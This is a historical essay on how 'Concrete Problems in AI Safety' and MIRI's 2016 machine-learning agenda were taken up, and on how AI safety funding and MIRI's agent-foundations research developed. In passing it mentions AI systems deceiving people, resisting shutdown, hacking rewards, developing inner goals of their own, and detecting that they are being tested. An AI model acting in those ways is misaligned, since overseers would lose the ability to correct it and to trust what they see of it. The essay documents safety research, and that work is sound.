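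| Safe exploration: the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet | None | None |
| None | Robust human imitation, conservative concepts, mild optimization, averting instrumental incentives | None |

MIRI's four extra problems were about limiting what a powerful system does. Three aim to have the system imitate a trusted person, make things of the ordinary kind (for example, a normal screwdriver instead of a minuscule one that technically counts), or stop once it has done a job well enough. The fourth, "averting instrumental incentives", aims to remove the system's reasons to deceive people, gather resources or resist shutdown. It includes corrigibility, which *Concrete Problems* mentions only in passing.

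Four of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* had a counterpart in MIRI's machine-learning agenda, so subject matter explains little of the difference in uptake. Some of the ideas even came from the same people. In MIRI's agenda, Taylor and colleagues thanked Christiano for many of their initial ideas and, to a lesser extent, Amodei and Olah, all three of whom co-wrote *Concrete Problems*.

### The same problem in both papers

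The two agendas overlap most clearly on side effects. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps but breaks a vase, and the route around the vase takes seven. The robot scores 6 by breaking the vase and 3 by avoiding it, so it breaks the vase. A penalty of 5 for broken vases would fix this, but a real room contains too many breakable things for a programmer to list. Both papers therefore look for a general penalty on changing the world.

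Amodei and colleagues began with the simplest version, which penalises any difference between the room now and the room at the start. A robot trained this way would also try to prevent changes it didn't cause, including those made by people. A better version would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still can be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying something heavy. The result also depends on how the program represents the room, since a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing.

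"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising the robot's *potential* influence, using an existing measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's choice of actions can carry about what happens next. Empowerment is a poor measure of harm. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not, while somebody writing down everything the agent does gives the agent a very high score.

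Taylor and colleagues discussed a similar comparison with doing nothing, proposed by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, but focused on a different flaw. Suppose a system earns 10 points for building a family a house and loses 3 for the ways the house changes the family's life. It scores 7 if the family moves in and 10 if it keeps them out. Taylor and colleagues suggested exempting effects that follow causally from achieving the goal, such as the family having somewhere to live. They admitted that this would not separate wanted from unwanted effects perfectly, because the house might collapse and the exemption would cover that effect too.

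MIRI's paper arguably goes deeper here, since a penalty that punishes success is useless for any large task. But it ends with a conceptual puzzle, whereas *Concrete Problems* ends its discussion with an experiment. Researchers would build a toy world with a block to move and many vases, and test whether the agent learned to avoid the vases without being told to. They would rearrange the vases before every attempt so that the agent could not memorise their positions. If that worked, they could try real environments and then new tasks. MIRI could have proposed something similar. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, people at a 2016 colloquium it ran with MIRI discussed a test environment for low-impact agents in OpenAI Gym, a popular toolkit for reinforcement learning, but the section on impact measures in MIRI's paper does not include the idea.

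The two agendas differ in the same way on oversight. Amodei and colleagues suggested showing a learner its reward in only a random 10% of its attempts and checking whether it learned nearly as fast as usual. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system to produce a report with each action, such as a list of the books a story had borrowed from. They did not know what such reports should contain in general, and they proposed no experiment. They were more practical about mild optimization, for which they proposed a set of Atari-like games with deliberate glitches. A good method would score well without exploiting the glitches.

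### What counted as progress

The papers also set different standards of success. For unfamiliar situations, Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that often performs well and can detect when it is performing badly, whereas Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

They illustrated the problem with an old story about a neural network that seemed to distinguish American tanks from Soviet ones. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise brightness. A better system would detect that its examples could be sorted by either tank type or brightness, and ask a person which was intended.

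One method, "knows what it knows" learning, does this by keeping every hypothesis that is still plausible and answering only when they all agree. When the system is shown an American tank in sunshine, the hypothesis about tank type and the one about brightness disagree, so it asks. Under certain conditions it makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions. But researchers had efficient versions only for simple sets of hypotheses, one of which had to be correct, and nothing comparable for neural networks. Conformal prediction, a more practical method, gives a set of answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues thought this was not enough where a single error could be disastrous.

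A doctoral student who made a network somewhat better at recognising unfamiliar pictures would have made publishable progress on the problem as *Concrete Problems* stated it, but it would have been hard to say whether this was any progress by MIRI's standard. That standard may be the right one for a system that could kill people, but it leaves newcomers with very little to do in their first year.

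### How *Concrete Problems* spread

The first test environments came quickly. When OpenAI announced *Concrete Problems*, it said people were already building some of the problems into Gym. In November 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which contains eight small test environments. Four correspond directly to problems in *Concrete Problems*: side effects, reward hacking, distributional shift and safe exploration. In the side effects environment, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which the agent cannot retrieve it. Leike and colleagues tested two leading reinforcement learning methods, and neither solved the set satisfactorily. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, also at DeepMind, developed the comparison with a passive robot by proposing to penalise an agent for making situations unreachable that would have stayed reachable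 if it had done nothing.

Under scalable oversight, *Concrete Problems* suggests training a model to predict rewards that are hard to obtain. Christiano and Amodei, who both co-wrote the paper, also continued the work themselves, training such a reward model with colleagues in 2017.

The paper was still well known years later. Raji and Dobbe called it a commonly cited taxonomy in 2024, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of safety research, cites it. *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, a set of undated course notes from Simon Fraser University, says that many people find stories about superintelligence far-fetched, then uses the paper to introduce problems in systems that already exist. Olah had hoped the framing would work this way.

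However, some of this success was relabelling. Raji and Dobbe counted 170 papers in the survey behind *Concrete Problems*, and Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their topics. People who would have worked on it anyway could now cite *Concrete Problems* and describe their work as AI safety. Side effects and reward hacking are better evidence of uptake because there was much less earlier research on them.

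### How MIRI's agenda ended

Early each year Nate Soares predicted how much MIRI would achieve in each area, from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and later scored the largest result. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists the figures. Most of the machine-learning agenda belonged to the last two areas.

| Area | Predicted for 2016 | Achieved in 2016 | Predicted for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
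| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance, including corrigibility | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification, including value learning | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These are MIRI's assessments of its own work, but it had no obvious reason to judge the new agenda more harshly than the old one. The two areas that fell short were the ones closest to machine learning.

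MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, and that research priorities had shifted somewhat with their departure and the arrival of four new researchers. In a 2017 personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (the initials stand for the agenda's title), Taylor reported concrete work only on inductive ambiguity identification, which she had come to think was probably a dead end. She and her colleagues understood many of the other problems only slightly better than before, and still vaguely.

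Taylor mainly blamed the difficulty of the problems. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, usually because an existing method was flawed and people somehow did better. For logical uncertainty and self-trust, by contrast, researchers had a strong intuition that a solution must exist. She also preferred theory to experiments, and the new problems did not suit pure theory. It was unclear, for example, what mathematical statement would count as solving the problem of environmental goals.

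She had also spent little time on the agenda, although she officially led it. She mostly did other things, including work on logical induction, which made the official story "somewhat misleading". *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, an outside assessment of safety organisations, similarly concludes that MIRI's turn to machine learning was a smaller change than it had appeared, since most of its work was still on agent foundations.

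MIRI never formally closed the agenda. Research workshops in 2017 covered it and two other agendas, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). MIRI's researchers returned to the problems occasionally, but mostly did not find them tractable enough to make them a major focus. Late in 2017 MIRI was looking for software engineers, preferably with machine-learning experience, to try out ideas in code. It wanted them for a variety of new research avenues, according to *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update*.

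### Form, experiments, standing or effort?

If both agendas posed machine-learning problems, doing so was not enough to attract researchers. That does not refute the machine-learning version of the thesis, which treats posing such problems as necessary but not sufficient. MIRI's agenda also arguably did not fully qualify. Its problems were about learning systems, but few came with experiments to run on the field's own models. By Taylor's account, they were also less workable than MIRI's earlier problems in logic, so in turning to machine learning MIRI had given up the clear mathematical problems it was good at solving without gaining experiments in their place.

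MIRI published little on its 2016 agenda because it had committed little to it, so outsiders had few results to build on. But more commitment alone would probably not have been enough to spread the agenda. MIRI worked hard on the 2014 agenda and got results, but attracted few machine-learning researchers. Taylor's lack of effort was also partly due to the difficulty of the problems, since she kept finding others that felt better to work on.

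*Concrete Problems* came from researchers with better-known employers, and some of them could pursue the problems as part of their jobs. MIRI also noted that Open Philanthropy had declared an interest in funding such research. Open Philanthropy had hopes for MIRI's machine-learning work too, so MIRI had a willing funder but no large laboratory behind it. The success of *Concrete Problems* may also have hurt MIRI's agenda. The paper led MIRI to spend less time on outreach to AI researchers in general and more on people it already knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, just when it had an agenda better suited to the wider audience.

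The effects of standing and ready experiments are hard to separate, because the same people had both. The off-switch game shows that a respected group could attract interest with a theoretical problem. But the vase experiment gave students work they could start immediately, which a group's reputation alone does not provide. The experiments probably account for much of the work on side effects, since DeepMind's researchers built a test very like the one *Concrete Problems* had suggested. But they might have paid less attention to the same suggestion if it had come from MIRI.

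Taylor became less keen on writing for outsiders. She still thought making research understandable to them was slightly beneficial on balance, since it could bring in people, money and prestige. But she thought they were worse than people in the field at telling good alignment research from bad, so trying to please them would favour worse work. If she was right, the wider uptake of *Concrete Problems* is good evidence that its problems were easier to take up, but much weaker evidence that they were the better ones to solve.

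## Did the money and researchers arrive before the tractable problems?

Both machine-learning agendas of 2016 appeared after AI safety had begun to attract substantial funding. If donors started giving before anyone had written such an agenda, it cannot have persuaded them to start. It might still have drawn researchers or persuaded donors to keep giving.

### The sequence from 2012 to 2017

| Date | Event | Money |
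|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition | |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; MIRI publishes its agenda in December | About $1.75 million spent on AI safety that year |
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute (FLI) conference in Puerto Rico and open letter | Elon Musk pledges $10 million |
| July 2015 | FLI selects 37 projects | About $7 million, including $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy |
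| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI | $1 billion in pledges, mostly for building AI |
| June and July 2016 | *Concrete Problems*, then MIRI's machine-learning agenda | |
| August 2016 | Stuart Russell launches the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley | $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy makes a grant to OpenAI | $30 million |

The 2014 figure comes from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which covers organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did almost all of this work in 2014. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had such programmes. These rough estimates exclude mainstream research on topics such as verification, and are based on an assumed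 cost of $300,000 a year for each researcher at a company.

Musk's pledge was nearly six times what the field had spent in 2014, and it came 17 months before *Concrete Problems*. But the money reached researchers slowly. AI Impacts assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their grants in 2016 and the rest later. Most of the research the pledge funded therefore took place around the same time as the machine-learning agendas or afterwards, although the pledge itself came well before them.

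OpenAI's billion dollars should not count as safety funding, because AI Impacts estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of only about one full-time safety researcher at the end of 2016.

Russell's centre is a better example of money for safety research. He already had a $342,727 grant from the Future of Life Institute, listed in its *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, to study how AI systems could learn what people want from their behaviour. The centre opened two months after *Concrete Problems*, but it continued a line of research that donors had supported the year before. In early 2017, new academic centres, including Russell's, had money but needed people, and AI Impacts warned that their slow hiring could hold back the field's spending.

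*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 dataset of events in the field, gives the $5.6 million figure for the centre. It also lists $43.2 million in Open Philanthropy funding for technical safety in 2017, most of which was the grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of that arrangement, so Open Philanthropy was buying influence over a leading laboratory as well as research.

### Why Musk gave

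Musk attended the Puerto Rico conference, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre he advised. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his reason for the gift: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and so was committing the money. Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the open letter, as did the founders of DeepMind.

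Musk was probably convinced of the danger before the letter. Burden and colleagues list him among the notable people who praised *Superintelligence*. In October 2014 he compared work on AI to "summoning the demon", according to socalTECH's report on his gift, *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015). The letter may have had more effect on when he gave, and on his confidence that respectable scientists would use the money.

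His stated reason was about who was worried, and he named no problem he wanted them to solve. This fits the prestige explanation, and so does Open Philanthropy's account of the conference. The Open Philanthropy staff who attended thought it had attracted prominent people with no previous interest in AI safety and led many of them to take the subject more seriously.

However, the signatories had also argued that people could pursue concrete research directions immediately. Musk may have trusted them about that as well as about the danger. If so, he made his decision partly because he believed the problems were tractable, but he was relying on other people's judgement and not on a finished agenda.

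### MIRI's problems among the priorities

The letter came with a list of research that its organisers considered worthwhile. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), divided the list into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term priorities included the effects of automation on jobs, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons, and computer science research on making systems reliable. More than 8,000 people had signed the letter by the time this version appeared.

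MIRI's problems featured prominently in the long-term part. Russell and colleagues cited MIRI's reports on all four topics in highly reliable agent design, along with its work on cooperation by proof. They also raised the Löbian obstacle and said it was not yet clear whether anyone could overcome it, or whether other equally strong methods of verification would face a similar one.

The list also included value learning and corrigibility. Russell and colleagues wrote that theoretical and practical work on corrigibility seemed "tractable and useful". They were more reserved about the foundations of reasoning and decision-making, saying only that solutions might make very capable systems more reliable and predictable.

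MIRI therefore had a chance to reach far beyond its own readers. Weeks after it published its agenda, a document backed by leading AI researchers recommended the same problems, and a donor offered money for work on them. The researchers' signatures do not show that they had read the list closely or wanted to work on anything in it, but these problems had more prestige and money behind them in 2015 than ever before.

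The list also included problems posed in machine-learning terms. Russell and colleagues asked whether a system that had learned a human concept would still apply it sensibly in a radically new situation, and said little work existed on this. They discussed systems that might manipulate their own reward signals, suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn people's preferences, and pointed to existing work on verifying neural networks.

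Musk gave before anyone had published an agenda devoted to machine-learning safety, but the list attached to the letter already included some of the problems such an agenda would contain. The order of events therefore counts less against the machine-learning version of the thesis than it first appears to.

### What the 37 grants paid for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited proposals in January 2015, with a deadline of 1 March. Nearly 300 people or teams applied. FLI announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that it planned to award 37 of them about $7 million, though its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page puts the total at $6.5 million.

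The published summaries allow a rough count by each project's main type of research.

| Type of project | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning form | 12 | Predicting when a deep network will be wrong; learning preferences from people who plan badly |
| Formal theory in MIRI's style | 2 | Corrigible and embedded agents; agents that reason about their own modifications |
| Formal verification | 2 | Proving that software for driving or flying is safe |
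| Other technical AI research | 7 | Robots that explain their decisions; programs that follow moral rules |
| Forecasting, strategy, economics, law and policy | 10 | Control of autonomous weapons; the path to superintelligence |
| Conferences and education | 4 | Workshops and a summer school |

Three of the 12 projects classified as machine learning are borderline, including one on the economics of many AI systems interacting, so a stricter count would give nine. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy, not to a technical project.

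About half of the 23 technical projects were framed as machine-learning problems, a year before *Concrete Problems* appeared. Brian Ziebart proposed to make systems less confident in unfamiliar situations, where standard methods tend to be overconfident. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society, wanted systems to notice situations their designers had not anticipated and ask people for help. Both ideas are close to what *Concrete Problems* later called distributional shift. Daniel Weld's project was about harmful side effects, and Paul Christiano's was about overseeing systems whose work is too complex for a person to check unaided.

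Some of the same people were involved in both the grants and the later agenda. Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt received grants, and Dario Amodei helped choose the recipients. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Amodei argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. All three co-wrote *Concrete Problems* the year after the grants. The money may have led to the agenda rather than the reverse, but these researchers were already interested in safety and might have written the paper without the grants.

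MIRI's kind of theory did less well, receiving two grants. FLI awarded $250,000 to MIRI for a project with the same title as Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. The other grant went to Ramana Kumar, who planned to build working models of agents that use the partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle. He hoped this would interest researchers who write proof-checking software. Kumar co-wrote the paper on proof checkers with Benja Fallenstein, so he was not new to MIRI's problems.

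Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, took up MIRI's question but rejected its method, objecting that proof-based systems run into the Löbian obstacle and depend on unrealistic assumptions about the world. He proposed studying systems that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that experience supports. He expected this approach to have a high impact because of its "practicality and tractability".

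These results count against the view that money and prestige alone determine what researchers work on. MIRI's problems were on the same list as the machine-learning problems, with the same signatories and donor, but they led to far fewer funded projects. However, the rejected proposals are confidential, so there may have been more interest in MIRI's problems than the funded projects suggest, and there were many more machine-learning researchers than logicians to begin with. Open Philanthropy, which saw all the proposals, thought the panel had judged them on quality without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or people already in AI safety.

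### Did the applicants need new problems?

The response is also relevant to the simple version of the thesis. Applicants had about six weeks to describe a project, and most would not have had time to invent a field of research. Many must have already had a suitable problem in mind or been able to adapt one from their own work. They were probably held back more by a lack of money, or of a reason to connect their work with safety, than by a lack of workable problems.

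It is uncertain how many of them changed direction. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers would relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. It judged nine of the projects promising and unlikely to have happened without the grants, and four others particularly likely to help the field grow. It thought the recipients of eight more, all people or organisations in the effective altruism community, would probably have done something similar anyway. Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth and had little confidence in these figures.

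FLI reported that the programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers by then, and that grantees had organised or attended 87 workshops. Steinhardt ran one at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2016. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost. The money got a number of academics to try the subject, but few of the grants could have supported a research group.

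### Were donors paying for problems to be found?

A defender of the tractability thesis could reply that the early donors knew the field was short of good problems and were paying people to find some. In its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told applicants that they did not need previous publications on the topic, because it wanted people to enter areas that were new to them. It looked for research too speculative or long-term for the usual funders, and planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas turned out to be most promising. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, wanted scientists to start asking the questions, since FLI did not have the answers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*.

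Open Philanthropy's staff reasoned similarly in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), writing that it was too early to be confident about which research would matter and that they hoped experts from different backgrounds would try a range of approaches. They valued the grant partly for the research and partly for its effect on a very young field. For example, they did not want talented applicants to be rejected and give up on the subject.

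This reply is convincing about FLI and Open Philanthropy, but it changes the thesis. If donors will fund a search for tractable problems, a field can raise its first few million dollars through concern about the danger and a reasonable hope of finding some. Tractable problems are then partly a result of funding, and the claim that donors wait for them is wrong.

The thesis might still be right about later funding, since donors will presumably stop paying for a search that finds nothing. The Future of Life Institute's second round of grants, in 2018, was narrower than the first and concentrated on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). But the money came from Musk's original pledge (Future of Life Institute, 2018), so the round does not show that good results attracted new donations.

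Open Philanthropy's spending is more informative, because it grew quickly after the 2016 agendas appeared. The increase fits the idea that machine-learning problems helped keep money coming, but there are other explanations. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in March 2015, before the grants had produced any results. Karnofsky's reasons in 2016 included how soon AI might transform society. The foundation also increased its support for MIRI, whose main work was not framed as machine learning.

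### Did deep learning draw both?

Visible progress in AI is the main rival explanation, because it could have attracted money and researchers regardless of which problems were available. Burden and colleagues give both it and Bostrom's book a large role, and many of the people involved said similar things at the time. Russell and colleagues opened their list of priorities with recent successes in speech recognition, image classification and driverless cars, and argued that this progress made it timely to study how to make AI beneficial. FLI repeated the argument when it invited proposals.

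Several grantees gave similar reasons. Weld mentioned systems that had learned to play Atari games, and argued that preventing side effects would become critical as people began to use such methods in the real world. Fuxin Li pointed out that deep networks had transformed computer vision, but that they could make far more errors when a picture was changed in ways too small for people to see. Bart Selman wrote that AI researchers generally agreed that progress was accelerating. Applicants had an incentive to make their work sound urgent, but the success of deep learning had made at least Li's problem important.

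An earlier episode supports this explanation. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which Dietterich later led, convened a panel of AI researchers on the field's long-term future. As Russell and colleagues recount, the panel was sceptical that machines would rapidly improve themselves to superhuman levels, but still recommended more research on that possibility and on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Despite the panel's prestige and recommendations, AI safety remained tiny for another five years. By the time of the Puerto Rico conference, deep learning had produced striking results, Bostrom had published his book, and a donor was willing to pay. Any of these could explain the difference, and the panel's scepticism may also have discouraged people.

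The timing makes it less likely that deep learning alone brought researchers and money into AI safety. The breakthrough came in 2012, but the field still had only two substantial research groups in 2014. Machine-learning researchers saw the progress before anyone else, and most responded by working on deep learning itself. The growth of AI safety seems to have also required people who argued that this progress was dangerous and donors who funded safety work.

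Deep learning experts also did not come first. Open Philanthropy found deep learning "somewhat under-represented" among the 2015 projects, and only a few of the project summaries mention neural networks. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets and a demanding application process had led some strong teams at leading institutions to withdraw. Such researchers could easily find money elsewhere, so a modest safety grant gave them little reason to change topic. Early on, deep learning therefore contributed mostly by making AI look important, including to researchers who used other methods.

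Researchers at the leading companies came later. AI Impacts estimated that DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had arrived in the last few weeks of the year. Some of the field's growth also came from several researchers leaving nonprofits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI. These hires followed *Concrete Problems*, as one would expect from the machine-learning version of the thesis, but they also came after DeepMind's Go program beat one of the world's best players in March 2016. Companies could also pay for safety research from their own budgets, without first convincing a donor.

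## Could the theory draw people and money once the field had grown?

By the end of 2017, AI safety had donors, academic centres and teams inside leading companies, so the following years are a second test of whether MIRI's theoretical work could attract researchers and money. That work should have grown with the rest of the field if a shortage of money had held it back, but fallen further behind if outsiders would fund or work on problems only in machine-learning form.

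### Emmy and the ten-dollar bill

MIRI's researchers first reorganised the problems. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey first posted online in 2018, compares two imaginary agents. Alexei acts on a video game's world from outside, as its player, and Hutter's AIXI is a good theory of agents like him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, like the agent in naturalized induction, and she can also alter herself because she is made of the same kind of parts as that world. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy as well as they felt they understood Alexei.

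They sorted the open problems into four groups:

- *Decision theory* is about what it means for Emmy to choose, when her choice is just another fact about the world. It includes logical counterfactuals.
- *Embedded world-models* covers reasoning with a model that is much smaller than the world. It includes logical uncertainty.
- *Robust delegation* is the problem of building a more intelligent successor and trusting it. It includes Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning.
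- *Subsystem alignment* is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. It was not one of the topics in the 2014 agenda.

An example from the first group shows how self-knowledge can mislead an agent. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*", where *x* is larger than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough will always find such a proof and take the $5, even though it seems that no such proof could exist.

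The cause is Löb's theorem, which is also why two FairBots cooperate. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose *P* is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of *P* is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic "if *A*, then *B*" is true whenever *A* is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
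3. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's formal system can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves *P*. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Like FairBot, the agent makes a statement true by acting on its proof, but this time it ends up with $5 instead of $10. Thinking for longer does not help. Demski and Garrabrant admitted that they had rigged the example slightly, since the agent takes the $10 by default and needs a proof only to take the $5. An agent that uses probabilities has a related difficulty, because once it is certain that it will take the $5, it has to divide zero by zero to work out what would happen if it took the $10.

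This problem is as precise as anything in the 2014 agenda, and just as far removed from trained neural networks. Subsystem alignment was closer to machine learning. Training a network is a search through a space of programs, and if the space is large enough, the search may find a program that pursues a goal of its own. In its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI listed a forthcoming paper on the subject by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others. The paper, published in 2019 as "Risks from Learned Optimization", framed the subject around machine-learning systems and introduced the term "inner alignment", now common among safety researchers. As in the 2014 agenda, a topic spread after someone stated it for learning systems.

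The rest of *Embedded Agency* drew academic work more slowly. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) appeared more than six years after the survey. Wyeth and Hutter set out to state AIXI's supposed failures as an embedded agent precisely and to prove that they occur. They concentrated on a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. Hutter invented AIXI and works at Google DeepMind, so few people were better placed to take up the question.

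### Research that outsiders could not see

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Nate Soares's *2018 Update* (2018) explained the policy and the research directions MIRI had begun in 2017. The new work included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, that would be easier to understand and align. Because the new work relied on writing software, MIRI could employ engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician it had needed before. MIRI also continued the 2014 programme, partly in public.

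Soares thought that explaining half-formed ideas took too much time. Michael Faraday filled notebooks with experiments on electricity and magnetism, and most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell turned the results into a few equations.

He also worried that a good theory might help people build dangerous systems. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, makes a computation more reliable but no faster. If MIRI's results were like that, it should publish them widely. But they might be more like probability theory, which isn't needed to run an image classifier but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Researchers, including Soares, had also found that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

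He also wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory, and were not supposed to. He thought the results were valuable because they made people less confused, but he agreed that the field did not recognise this kind of progress. He knew of no venue in AI for a paper whose main claim was that its authors were now slightly less confused.

Soares also explained that MIRI had not become secretive earlier because it expected secrecy to make hiring and fundraising harder and to deprive it of useful criticism. By 2018 MIRI could accept these drawbacks because money was less scarce and many other people were doing outreach. The growth of AI safety therefore helped MIRI withdraw from the wider research community, and Soares now said that influencing the field of machine learning was not MIRI's aim.

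Hiring was slow at first. MIRI aimed to add ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, and in its 2018 fundraiser it reported having hired two so far. Outsiders also lost access to at least one relevant result. Soares said he had solved the original version of the tiling problem and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." Demski and two colleagues were still working on tiling in 2025.

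MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. This judgment applied to the newer, mostly private project, not to the 2014 agenda, though both came from the belief that people had to understand intelligence much better before they could align it.

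The public work that MIRI found most interesting that year belonged to the older tradition. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of several ways to divide up a situation, instead of a fixed starting point. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" is a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Roughly, such an agent works with sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst case in the set. For example, it could learn that every second bit in a stream is a 0 without any theory of the other bits.

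Money was not the obstacle at this point. Besides the $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, MIRI received $903,000 in 2020 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, and about $1.1 million from other donors. It expected to spend just over $7.4 million. But its largest research effort over the previous few years had been the project that failed, so most of its budget growth since 2014 probably did little for the original problems.

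### The end of MIRI's theory team

MIRI began to cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and moved towards policy and public communication in 2023. MIRI (2024) described its new focus as informing policymakers and the public about the danger and trying to mobilise a response. Its leaders had come to think technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the release of ChatGPT had made governments and the public more willing to listen than MIRI's leaders had expected. The move reversed MIRI's 2013 decision to give up most of its advocacy in order to work on mathematics.

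The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to work independently. According to *MIRI updates*, MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways. In the discussion that followed, someone at MIRI wrote that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the commenter personally thought it was good that the research existed.

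The people who had believed in these problems longest had stopped funding them, which is significant evidence against the programme. But they may have stopped because the work would take too long, even if the problems were workable and relevant. MIRI's leaders expected very powerful AI soon, possibly within a few years, and Soares had already argued in 2020 that a project too slow to finish in time should be replaced by another.

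That August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant. He opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pay monthly. One reader warned that to earn a salary, he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level he then offered. He planned to continue his research on tiling to learn when AI systems would preserve their own safety and when people could justifiably trust an AI.

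Demski also thought secrecy had slowed the research significantly, because private work got less feedback. Soares had predicted the opposite in 2018. Demski was only one researcher, but he had worked under the policy for years and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its drawbacks.

Supporters set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, to give the team a new home. It applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received only relatively small amounts. Its organisers thought individuals would most likely apply for money separately. Some related work continued at ALTER, a small research institute. Its *ALTER Israel 2024 Mid-Year Update* reported work on infra-Bayesianism and expressed enthusiasm for new money for mathematical AI from ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*,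 a MIRI employee still maintained that the old team had clearly been a good bet at the time.

### Public money for mathematics

ARIA was part of a larger shift toward government funding for theoretical work on AI safety. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, started the Alignment Project fund. The institute says it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields.

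The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from February 2026, puts the Alignment Project's fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and mentions plans for a second round. The fund offers up to £1 million per project. The average grant in the first round was about £450,000, roughly three times the average of the Future of Life Institute's 37 grants in 2015, and competition was stiffer than in 2015.

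These sums cover experiments as well as theory. For example, the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, won a grant to study whether AI models can detect that someone is testing them. That grant alone pays for five full-time researchers for two years.

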